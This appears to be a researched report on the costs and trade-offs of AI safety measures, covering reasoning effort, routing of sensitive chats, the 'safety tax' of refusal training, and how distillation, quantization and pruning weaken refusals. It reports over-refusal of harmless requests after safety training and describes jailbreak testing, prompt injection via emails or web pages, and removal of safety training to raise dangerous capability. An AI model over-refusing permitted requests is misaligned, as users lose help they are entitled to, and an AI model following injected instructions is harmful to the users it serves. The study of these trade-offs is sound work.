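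Long instructions can affect quality too. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) uses a separate, shorter policy for each type of harm because the full version might impair the reasoning of some open models. A provider using this approach must identify the type of harm before choosing the policy. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) describes a method that uses both prompt and reasoning tokens, because it states the rules with every question and then prompts the model to check them again while it thinks.

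A developer can sometimes replace instructions with training. Before GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave its models extra cautionary prompts to stop them from overwriting users' data during computer work. It trained the GPT-5.6 models to take this care without the prompts, partly so that they could work more independently. The flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites and matched it on a measure that also required finishing the task. This moved a cost from every request to training, with little or no loss of protection on this test. The two smaller GPT-5.6 models did less well on complex tasks of this kind, so the choice of model still matters.

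### Who pays for the thinking

Developers who pay by the token can buy more reasoning, but under a monthly or free plan, extra reasoning raises the provider's costs without bringing in more money. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened two of ChatGPT's thinking settings, including the standard one, which it shortened again in February. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* attribute the January change to users' preference for faster answers. That is believable, but the change would also have saved OpenAI money, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

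The amount of thinking also differs between plans. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the August 2026 update gave Free and Go users the small GPT-5.6 Luna with a "Think" button for harder questions. Plus and Pro users got the larger Sol with an effort slider.

Readers of a company's safety tests need to know which of these settings it used. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), its report on that update, OpenAI says it ran all its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings it offers, because the vast majority of use happens there. It tested for dangerous capabilities at maximum effort. If more reasoning makes a model both safer and more capable, this approach tests the model's safety where it is least safe and its capabilities where it is most capable. A company that tested safety only at high effort would be reporting results for a setting that most of its users never use.

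Sol did show a weakness at the low setting. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of its messages complied with policy, against 96.7% for the model it replaced, so violations were three times as common. OpenAI built these conversations to be difficult, and it saw no increase in bad responses when it tried Sol with real users. Because all the safety tests used the lowest setting, they can't show whether more reasoning would have closed the gap. They could also miss failures that occur only during long reasoning, such as the unproductive loops that Zaremba and colleagues found.

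### Sending only sensitive conversations to a reasoning model

A provider can use more reasoning for some conversations than for others. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025), OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, for example those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. The announcement didn't limit this to paying customers. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that OpenAI had begun testing the system, which decided message by message and switched models only temporarily.

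On October 3, OpenAI began routing conversations with people in distress to GPT-5 Instant, its faster model, instead of GPT-5 Thinking. It had retrained Instant and reported that the model now handled these conversations as well as Thinking did. The change was meant to get people help sooner, and it also made the protection cheaper to provide.

OpenAI published results for the retraining but none for the routing alone. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that responses falling short of the company's standards became 65% to 80% less common. On a difficult set of mental health conversations, automated graders rated the new GPT-5 model 92% compliant, compared with 27% for the August version. This is good evidence that training can greatly improve a fast model, but it can't show how much the few weeks of extra reasoning helped users.

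In December 2025 OpenAI stopped switching Free and Go users to a reasoning model automatically, though they could still select one manually. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* puts the number affected in the hundreds of millions and suggests that most users didn't want to wait for slow answers. Sensitive conversations were already going to Instant, so people in distress probably lost little protection. But a "Thinking" option that users must select themselves is weak protection for anyone who doesn't know they need it, such as a user whose document contains a hidden instruction.

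### What selective reasoning saves

We can estimate the savings from selective reasoning using OpenAI's October figures. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages, signs of suicidal thoughts in 0.05%, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.03%. The groups overlap, so together they make up at most 0.09% of messages, or 900 in a million.

Suppose an ordinary message uses 1,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens, and extra reasoning adds 2,000 output tokens. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* lists GPT-5.2's prices as $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens. At these prices, a million ordinary messages cost $7,350.

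| Messages given extra reasoning | Number per million | Added cost | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | $28,000 | 381% |
| The 1% that a cautious detector flags | 10,000 | $280 | 3.8% |
| Only those that are truly sensitive | 900 | $25 | 0.3% |

The middle row is the most realistic. To catch most cases of something this rare, a detector has to accept many false alarms, and here at least nine in ten flagged messages would be harmless. The provider also has to run the detector on every message, which adds $50, or 0.7%, at five cents per million tokens read. The total of about 4.5% is less than an eightieth of the cost of thinking longer about every message, and 99% of users would avoid the wait.

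A provider gets these savings only if it can recognise a sensitive message before answering it. That is plausible for many conversations about distress, but much harder for prompt injection, where the user's request looks ordinary and the danger is in a web page or an email. Zaremba, Wu and their colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped most against prompt injection. A provider could instead add reasoning whenever the model reads outside material. That might be a small share of requests in a simple chat product, but an agent that browses the web or handles email reads such material at almost every step, so the cost would be close to that of reasoning longer every time.

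## Does safety training make a model less capable?

Unlike extra reasoning and longer prompts, safety training adds nothing to the cost of a request. But it changes the parameters a model uses for everything else. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous questions might therefore make it worse at mathematics or programming, and customers would get a weaker product for the same price.

### The alignment tax

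Researchers at Anthropic tested for this loss, which they called an alignment tax, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They put fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before test questions and compared scores with and without them. On two programming tests, the conversations lowered the smaller models' scores but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On a word-prediction test, the conversations caused a small loss that didn't depend much on model size. The researchers warned that interventions stronger than a prompt, which is a mild one, might cause larger losses.

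*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of training GPT-3 on people's rankings of its answers. A second model learned to predict the rankings, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to score well with that model. GPT-3 became more helpful but did worse on some tests of reading comprehension, common sense and French translation. OpenAI greatly reduced these losses by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training, which was predicting ordinary text, and people liked the answers just as much.

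Anthropic then used the same method to make models both helpful and harmless. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that small models did much worse on tests after this training, but the two largest did as well as before or better. They think this is partly because large models forget less when they learn something new. The training also taught the models to follow instructions, which raises test scores, and that gain could have hidden a loss caused by the harmlessness training.

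The loss of capability also depends on how far a developer pushes the training. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that the loss grew as the model's answers scored higher with the reward model, the second model that rates them during training. Of the remedies the paper compared, averaging the model's parameters from before and after the training worked best.

### The "Safety Tax" experiment

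*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models, using a simplified version of the process that the Chinese company DeepSeek described for its R1 model. A developer first trains a chat model to reason at length, then trains it on safety examples. Huang and colleagues skipped the first stage by downloading three finished reasoning models, all built from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. They then trained each one on 1,000 safety examples for five passes.

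The study compared two safety-training datasets. DirectRefusal pairs every harmful question with short, fixed thinking and a flat refusal, while SafeChain includes long reasoning before each answer. After training, the models answered 1,000 new harmful questions, and a moderation model counted the harmful answers. Their reasoning was tested on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The table shows the results for the main model, s1.1-32B, in percent.

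| Version | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7 | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 |
| After reasoning training | 60.4 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.8 | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 0.8 | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 |

On these tests, the safety tax is:

*safety tax = score before safety training − score after it*

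Safety training on SafeChain lowered the model's reasoning score by 7.1 points, and training on DirectRefusal lowered it by 30.9. Reasoning training had added only 22.6 points, so the model trained on DirectRefusal ended up worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from.

DirectRefusal probably had the larger effect on both safety and reasoning because its examples are so alike. Training a model on a thousand near-identical refusals, five times over, strongly teaches it to refuse, but also teaches it to reason briefly, which is a disadvantage in competition mathematics. SafeChain preserves long reasoning, but long reasoning can still lead to a harmful answer. When Huang and colleagues asked for a Spanish swear word, the model trained on SafeChain still tried to help but no longer found the right word.

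Safety training can also reduce a model's capability without making it safer. Training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of LIMO-32B, another of the three models, by 8.1 points, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The third model, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1, lost only 1.0 point. A related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's examples, so Huang and colleagues guessed that safety examples reduce capability less when they resemble the model's own writing.

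### Rewriting the examples in the model's own words

This guess fits how training works. Each example adjusts the model's parameters to make that example's words more probable. If the model would have written something similar anyway, the parameters barely need to change. An unfamiliar style requires larger changes, which can disturb the reasoning that depends on the same parameters.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the idea by having the model rewrite each safety example in its own words before training on it. They kept the original if the rewrite rambled or commented on the task. They tried this with DirectRefusal and two other datasets of about 1,000 examples each, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. The scores below are averages over four reasoning tests, which differed slightly between the 7B and 32B models.

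| Dataset and model | Before safety training | After original examples | After rewritten examples | Share of tax removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal, 7B | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 77% |
| R1-ACT, 7B | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 58% |
| STAR-1, 7B | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 20% |
| DirectRefusal, 32B | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 | 61% |

The 7B model stayed almost as safe, with its average safety score falling at most from 99.5% to 96.3%. The 32B model's safety fell more on a set of disguised harmful requests, where its unsafe answers rose from 8.4% to 18%, so part of its better reasoning score came from becoming less safe.

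Xie and colleagues also varied the amount of rewriting. When they rewrote all 600 examples instead of none, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, and the model's answers to mathematics problems stayed closer to those it gave before safety training. This is good evidence that the form of the examples matters. But rewriting also makes near-identical examples more varied, so the gain could come from a more familiar style, less repetition, or both. Rewriting helped least with STAR-1, whose examples already contain detailed reasoning, which suggests that repetition causes some of the loss in accuracy.

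Some of the measured tax may be over-refusal, since a model that declines a mathematics problem gets no marks even if it could have solved it. After training on DirectRefusal, the 7B model answered only about half of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, though it had answered all of them before. Xie and colleagues found that the trained models kept repeating stock safety phrases, and they think this explains why the wording of the models' answers to mathematics problems changed so much.

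### Gentler training

Training on the same safety dataset can reduce capability by very different amounts. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the 7B model lost 17.1 points after training on STAR-1. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, reported an average loss of only 1.1 points across five DeepSeek models, and 3.0 points for the 7B model. The models and tests differed, but so did the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Xie and colleagues used a rate five times as high, as Huang and colleagues had. The largest published losses therefore come from training at fairly high learning rates, and a developer would probably notice such a loss and try a lower rate.

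Another approach is to restrict what the training can change. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used a method called LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them. For a block of 4,096 × 4,096 parameters (about 16.8 million), the smallest correction, called rank 1, has only 8,192 parameters. Corrections of this size gave the best balance between safety and reasoning ability in their tests. The models were about as safe as after training all the parameters, and they kept nearly all their reasoning ability.

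Xie and colleagues used a version of LoRA to train a 7B model on examples rewritten in its own words. The model scored 98.7% on safety and 59.2 on reasoning, slightly up from 57.8 before training. With the original examples, the same gentle training settings left its safety score unchanged at 38.3%, so the model seems to have learned much more easily from the rewritten ones.

### Rewarding the model's own answers

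The methods above all train a model to imitate finished examples. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. It mixed harmful requests with mathematics and programming problems. A computer can check a mathematical result or run a program, but safety is harder to check, so GPT-4o scored whether the model's reasoning recognised the danger, whether the reasoning or answer contained anything harmful, whether the two agreed, and whether the refusal offered useful advice.

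They also changed how the training combines the two goals. At each step, the computer works out one direction in which to move the parameters to improve safety, *s*, and another to improve reasoning, *r*. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety step that works against reasoning:

*corrected safety step = s − [(s · r) / (r · r)] r*

For example, if moving north improves reasoning and moving south-east improves safety, the corrected safety step goes east. This prevents a direct conflict only for small steps and only on the kinds of problem in the training data.

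The 7B model's average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8 with the new method, SAVeR², and to 61.5 with training on STAR-1. SAVeR² therefore avoided 83% of STAR-1's 4.0-point loss. The 1.5B and 14B models finished slightly above their starting scores with SAVeR², whereas STAR-1 lowered them by 2.5 and 4.7 points. Differences of less than a point mean little, because one question on the 30-question AIME changes the five-test average by 0.7 points.

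The averages also hide some losses. The 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Some of the preserved ability must come from the extra practice in mathematics and programming, since scores in both subjects were lower when Sun and colleagues left that material out. They also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, but the only general test they report for it measures broad knowledge, and its score on that test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

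Over-refusal remained a larger problem. Before safety training, a model refused about 5% of harmless requests chosen to look suspicious. After SAVeR², it refused 48%, or 22% if the training included harmless requests of this kind. A customer with a legitimate medical or security question might notice these refusals much more than a one-point drop in mathematics.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also trained models on their own answers, but without a grader. An unchanged copy of the model is instructed to refuse harmful requests. The model being trained answers without that instruction, and training moves each token towards what the copy would have written. Across five small models, reasoning scores were 3.0 points higher on average than when the models imitated safe answers they had written earlier. So imitating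 examples in a model's own style doesn't prevent all of the loss in capability.

The copy's corrections were largest in the first ten tokens of an answer, where the model commits to helping or refusing. *EOPSA* (2026), which refines this approach, found that about 8% of tokens carried 80% of the training signal, and trained only on the tokens that matter for safety. Training a model to imitate whole answers also changes how it writes the other tokens, which does little for safety and may harm its other skills.

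### What large developers do differently

Most of these experiments add safety training to an open model that another developer has already finished. Large developers control the whole process and can train for safety and capability together, as OpenAI did in 2022 when it mixed ordinary text into its training from human feedback. They can also start safety training earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding made-up texts to the text a model first learns language from, to encourage good behaviour later, and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

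To measure the tax on a commercial model, researchers would need two versions that differ only in their safety training. Outsiders can't get both, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell, for example, whether Opus 5.5 would be better at mathematics without its safety training. The open-model experiments show that careless safety training can badly damage a model's abilities and that better methods can avoid most of the damage. A large company that sells a model for its intelligence has every reason to use the better methods, so its tax is probably nearer the low end of these results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that one must reduce the other.

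### Do small models lose more?

If safety training damaged small models more than large ones, a company would have a reason to give its cheap products less safety training. Anthropic's 2022 results suggest that small models are damaged more, but later experiments on reasoning models conflict with those results. The table shows the change in average reasoning score when researchers trained models of different sizes on the same safety data.

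| Experiment | Data and model family | Change in points, by number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | SafeChain, Qwen3 | 0.6B: −12.7; 1.7B: −5.1; 8B: +0.2 |
| Fu and colleagues | SafeChain, R1-Distill | 1.5B: −1.4; 8B: −3.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | STAR-1, R1-Distill | 1.5B: −1.2; 7B: −3.0; 8B: −1.1; 14B: −1.4; 32B: +1.3 |
| Sun and colleagues | STAR-1, R1-Distill | 1.5B: −2.5; 7B: −4.0; 14B: −4.7 |
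| Xie and colleagues | DirectRefusal, s1.1 | 7B: −46.6; 32B: −26.3 |

The Qwen3 models show the clearest advantage for size, but SafeChain didn't make the largest of them safer either. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 34%. In the R1-Distill models, the loss often grows with size. The last row covers only the three tests that both models took, on which the smaller model lost far more. After Xie and colleagues rewrote the examples, however, the losses on those tests were nearly equal, at 9.2 points for the 7B model and 8.8 for the 32B model.

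*The Alignment Veto* (2025) also found no significant link between model size and the "safety tax" across 17 models, but it defines the tax as how much more often a model refuses sensitive questions than harmless ones. That gap depended on how developers had trained the models, and in two model families it widened with each further stage of training.

Crude safety training may therefore damage small models more easily, especially those below about 2 billion parameters, but there is no consistent pattern above that size. The new methods also work on small models. With Fu and colleagues' method, the smallest Qwen3 model lost 3.7 points instead of 12.7, and the 1.7B model lost nothing. A company that already uses such methods on its flagship would have little reason to give its small models less safety training just to preserve their capability.

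## What do distillation and compression do to safe behaviour?

A company can make a model cheaper to run by distilling it into a smaller one, storing its numbers less precisely, or removing parts of it. Any of these can change how often the model refuses harmful requests. With open models, researchers can compare the cheaper version directly with the original.

### Distilling ordinary tasks

A distilled model (the student) learns how the larger model (the teacher) responds only to the kinds of request in the training examples. Examples meant to teach general skills contain few harmful requests, so the student rarely sees the teacher refuse. If the student has already had safety training, training it on thousands of helpful answers can also make it more likely to help with any request, including harmful ones.

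*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) tested distillation on three student models that already refused most harmful requests. Each student learned from a larger model in its own family, using a standard set of about 15,000 harmless instructions. The training gave equal weight to matching a reference answer and to matching the probabilities the larger model assigned to each possible next token.

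The researchers did this once with plain text and once with a chat template, the set of markers that normally separates the user's words from the model's. In both cases, they tested the students with the chat template. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two tests.

| Student | Test | Before distillation | After, plain text | After, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
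| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

Training with plain text did less damage than training with the chat template, but the student models also learned less. Their instruction-following scores rose from 20–22 to 24–25 with plain text and to 29–30 with the chat template.

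Much of the damage to safety would have happened without a teacher model. When the researchers trained Gemma only on the same reference answers, using the chat template, its SORRY-Bench figure rose to 53.2%, slightly worse than after distillation. Llama was the only model that did much worse on HarmBench with a teacher (39.8%) than without one (22.5%).

Budathoki and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that the student's template matters more than the teacher's. When teacher and student used different templates, the Llama and Gemma students became at most 2.3 points less safe, whichever model had the chat template. The large losses in safety occurred only when the templates matched, perhaps because a student learns less overall from a teacher that uses a different template.

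### Distilling safe answers

Adding refusals to the training examples, an obvious remedy, can make the student model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three small open models to imitate them. On 3,150 new prompts, the teacher gave unsafe answers only 3.1% of the time, but all three students gave unsafe answers more often than they had before the training.

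| Student | Unsafe answers before (%) | After all of o1-mini's answers | After simple refusals only | Maths score before (%) | After all answers | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 61.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 92.1 | 87.5 | 87.7 |

The increase for Llama was small enough to be chance, but those for Gemma and Qwen held up when the researchers repeated the training.

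Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to what they call boundary answers, in which o1-mini engaged with a sensitive subject without giving anything harmful away. It might discuss controversial history, for example, or steer a role-play away from danger. A student model can easily learn to engage with such requests without learning where to stop. A language model sorted the examples and classed 33% as boundary answers and 57% as simple refusals.

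Training on the simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than at the start and more than halved the damage to Gemma's safety. This version also involved less training, but that probably doesn't explain the improvement, because less training should have restored the maths scores too, and they barely recovered. The remaining maths loss of four to nine points is a safety tax like those in the previous section. Training only on refusals can also cause over-refusal, which a test of harmful prompts can't detect.

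### Distilled reasoning models

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) compared one of the small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 with Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same underlying architecture. On scales where 100 is best, the distilled model scored 73.4 for answering harmful requests safely, and Llama scored 96.6. For resisting jailbreaks, the distilled model scored 43.9 and Llama 55.4. The distilled model was no more willing than Llama to answer harmless questions. The two models had different training after their common starting point, so missing safety training could explain the gap just as well as distillation.

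The paper's most striking result is a fall in "adversarial robustness" from 56.9 to 2.6. This score comes from ordinary language tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive, with the wording altered to confuse the model, so it has little to do with refusing harmful requests. Deniz and colleagues think that imitating R1's exact text made the student brittle. They also found that the student's internal numbers barely resembled Llama's on the same prompts.

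However, a score of 2.6 is far below what guessing would achieve, which is at least 33 because these tasks have two or three possible answers. The model probably often failed to give a usable answer, perhaps because its reasoning ran past the 2,048-token limit. Another R1-distilled model, based on Qwen3-8B, scored 65.6 on the same tests, so distillation from R1 doesn't necessarily cause such a low score.

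### Rounding the model's numbers

Quantization rounds each of a model's parameters to one of a limited set of values, without retraining the model. With 8 bits there are 256 possible values, and with 4 bits there are 16.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format, using six open models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The formats whose names start with Q are common on personal computers. AWQ and GPTQ are two other ways of making 4-bit copies. For each format, the table shows the largest change in refusals, up or down, for any model. A language model judged the answers.

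| Format | Approximate bits | Copies tested | Largest change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 51.4 |

In the Q formats, refusals hardly changed until precision fell below 4 bits. With AWQ and GPTQ, they could fall sharply at 4 bits, often without the usual quality checks detecting a problem. In seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies, quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals, counted separately, fell by 12 to 68 points. The worst was a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B. Kadadekar's quality scores mostly measure how closely an answer matches a reference text, so a test of factual accuracy might have caught some of these failures.

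The number of bits alone is therefore a poor guide to safety. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, looked for the reason in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts at full precision but only 34.8% at 4 bits, though the 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style. Qwen2.5 3B became less safe at 4 bits on a different test, in which Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer. The 4-bit copy went on to give harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0% at full precision. The third model showed no clear change.

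Kaya then altered the models with random errors as large as those from rounding. These moved refusals up or down by a few points but had almost no effect on average. When Kaya reversed the real rounding errors, the change in refusals reversed too. So whether a copy becomes more or less safe depends on the particular errors its format produces. Copies in the Q4_K_M format showed no shift, which agrees with Kadadekar's results.

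A few alarming examples from a quantized model don't show that it has become less safe. Even 8-bit copies gave a different verdict from the original on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes cancelled out and the overall rate stayed about the same.

Studies from 2025 disagree, much as these results would lead us to expect. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports that every quantization method it tested reduced safety, while *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), which used 4,268 human-rated answers, found that the effect depended on the model. The choice of model can also matter far more than precision. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), five full-precision models refused between 10.2% and 74.9% of harmful medical requests. Quantizing Meditron-7B, the model that refused least often, to 4 bits lowered its refusal rate from 10.2%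 to 7.3%.

### Rounding the model's working memory

A provider can also leave a model's parameters unchanged and quantize its key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation. The cache takes up a lot of memory in long conversations, so shrinking it lets the same hardware serve more people.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested KV cache quantization on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*. They counted how many of the requests each model originally refused it complied with after quantization. They also measured perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, where lower is better.

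Reducing the number of bits didn't always damage refusals before perplexity. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals at 4 bits while its perplexity rose by only 3%, so a provider checking only perplexity would have missed the problem. Llama 3.1 had lost only 1.7% of its refusals at 3 bits, but its perplexity was already poor. Qwen2.5 7B failed on both measures at 6 bits, so no provider would have sold that version. Gemma 2 9B was safe at 3 bits but lost 91.8% of its refusals at 2 bits.

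Compression to 8 bits also reduced refusals in some cases. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals under one 8-bit setting and 7.1% under a more precise one.

Part of the explanation is that refusal depends on a small fraction of the numbers in the cache. The simplest kind of quantization uses the same step size for all the numbers in a layer:

*step size = widest range of values ÷ (2ᵇ − 1)*

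Here *b* is the number of bits. Suppose the widest set of values covers a range of 100, and another set, which matters for refusal, covers a range of 5. With 4 bits and a shared scale, the step is 100 ÷ 15, or about 6.7, so rounding can erase the differences that matter for refusal. Perplexity may hardly change, because it reflects all the values together. Giving the second set its own scale would reduce its step to 0.33.

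Separate scales work for some models. In others, refusal depends on the values with the widest ranges, or on many layers at once, so the provider has to keep some layers at full precision. Xu and colleagues devised a procedure to identify which repair a model needs. It takes about 35 minutes on one GPU, which costs about 60 cents at the $1 an hour assumed earlier. The repairs restored up to 97% of the lost refusals, added less than 1% to the delay and typically used up to 7% more memory, so a provider saves very little by skipping them.

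### Removing parts of the model

Pruning removes parameters or whole layers from a model and usually requires some retraining. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), small models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts before some of their layers were removed, and 29% to 51% afterwards.

The retraining data largely determined how much of the model's refusal behaviour returned. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. Retraining that included safety examples restored both kinds of refusal. A method that devoted its whole training budget to other skills produced a model that refused only 6% of harmless prompts but just 50% of unsafe ones. Customers might well prefer this model, since most would notice only that it refused less.

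Pruning can also spare the parts of a model that matter for refusal, as the method in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) does whenever a prompt looks like an attack. With 30% of the model pruned, refusal rates were up to 50% higher than with a similar method that ignored safety and used the same amount of computing.

### Are small models easier to jailbreak?

Any of these methods can damage safety, but a small model might also be less safe because it is small. In *aiXamine*, overall scores for safety, security and privacy rose steeply with model size up to about 4 billion parameters, then levelled off. These scores include tests of factual accuracy, on which large models would be expected to do better. The scores (out of 100) for resisting jailbreaks alone look quite different.

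| Family | Resistance to jailbreaks, by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B: 54.5; 2B: 62.8; 4B: 98.6; 9B: 98.8; 27B: 99.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 53.5; 4B: 49.2; 12B: 49.7; 27B: 48.0 |
| Llama 3.1 to 3.3 | 1B: 67.6; 3B: 58.3; 8B: 55.4; 70B: 47.8 |

Qwen was the only family whose larger models were harder to jailbreak. The smallest Llama resisted jailbreaks better than the largest, possibly because some of the tests hide the request in a code that a very small model can't read. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment with larger student models, of 12 to 14 billion parameters, unsafe answers still rose by 6.8 points for Gemma and 0.9 for Qwen, so the model family seemed to matter more than size.

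The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reached a similar view. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) compared models' scores on a graduate-level science test with their resistance to attacks in a competition. Capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). More capable models did slightly better, but Davies attributes most recent progress to deliberate investment. The institute needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later.

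Protection also varied within a single model. In one case, it took about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about 10 minutes to get other harmful content. Some of that investment went into separate classifiers, so these times reflect the protection of the whole product, not just the model. A small model in a cheap product can therefore be well protected if its maker pays for the protection. However, the institute eventually jailbroke every model it tried.

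### When a small model knows too little to be dangerous

A model that complies with a dangerous request does little harm if its answer is wrong. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, combines the two in one measure:

*effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance*

Suppose a small model gets 30% of dangerous chemistry questions right and complies with 90% of requests, for a score of 0.27 (0.3 × 0.9). A large model that gets 80% right but complies with only 10% scores 0.08, so it is safer while its safeguards hold. If someone removes them and compliance rises to 90%, its score rises to 0.72.

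FAR.AI tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters on questions about hazardous chemistry. Knowledge increased with model size, and so did effective dangerous capability once the researchers had removed the safety training. This supports spending more on protecting large models against misuse that requires expertise. The argument doesn't extend to harms that require none, such as following an instruction hidden in an email or encouraging someone to harm themselves. The knowledge in small models is also increasing, and even Haiku 5.5 has a filter for weapons questions.

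### What repairs cost

Two 4-bit copies of one model can behave so differently that each one has to be tested. Kadadekar tried to reduce this work by looking at how a model words its refusals. Copies that had become dangerous tended to lose the original's standard opening phrases. Using a score based on this, Kadadekar rated 23 of 45 copies as low-risk and marked the other 22 for full testing, including all ten that were dangerous or nearly dangerous. This would cut the testing by about half, but Kadadekar tuned the score on the same copies, so it may miss problems in new ones.

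Safety reasoning is a more expensive repair. Deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of teaching a model to think through its safety rules, can make a small model generate hundreds of extra tokens on a trivial question. In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) taught three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters to reason about safety only when they needed to. The small models first learned from 10,000 examples of safety reasoning written by a larger reasoning model. The researchers then identified the kinds of jailbreak that the small models had originally failed to refuse, and ran a second round of training on 1,500 reasoning examples of those kinds and 2,750 direct answers to ordinary questions and plainly harmful requests.

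The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 3B.

| Version | Successful jailbreaks (%) | General knowledge score (%) | Tokens per answer on a common-sense test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.7 | 64.6 | 37 |
| Trained to refuse directly | 18.5 | 61.9 | 27 |
| Trained to reason about every request | 11.2 | 63.5 | 331 |
| EASE | 5.4 | 64.0 | 35 |

At Haiku 5.5's output price, a million of these common-sense answers would cost about $166 from the model that always reasons and $18 from the EASE model. The EASE models used safety reasoning on about 80% of the jailbreaks and never on the general tests. Unlike the selective systems described earlier, they don't need a separate detector to trigger reasoning.

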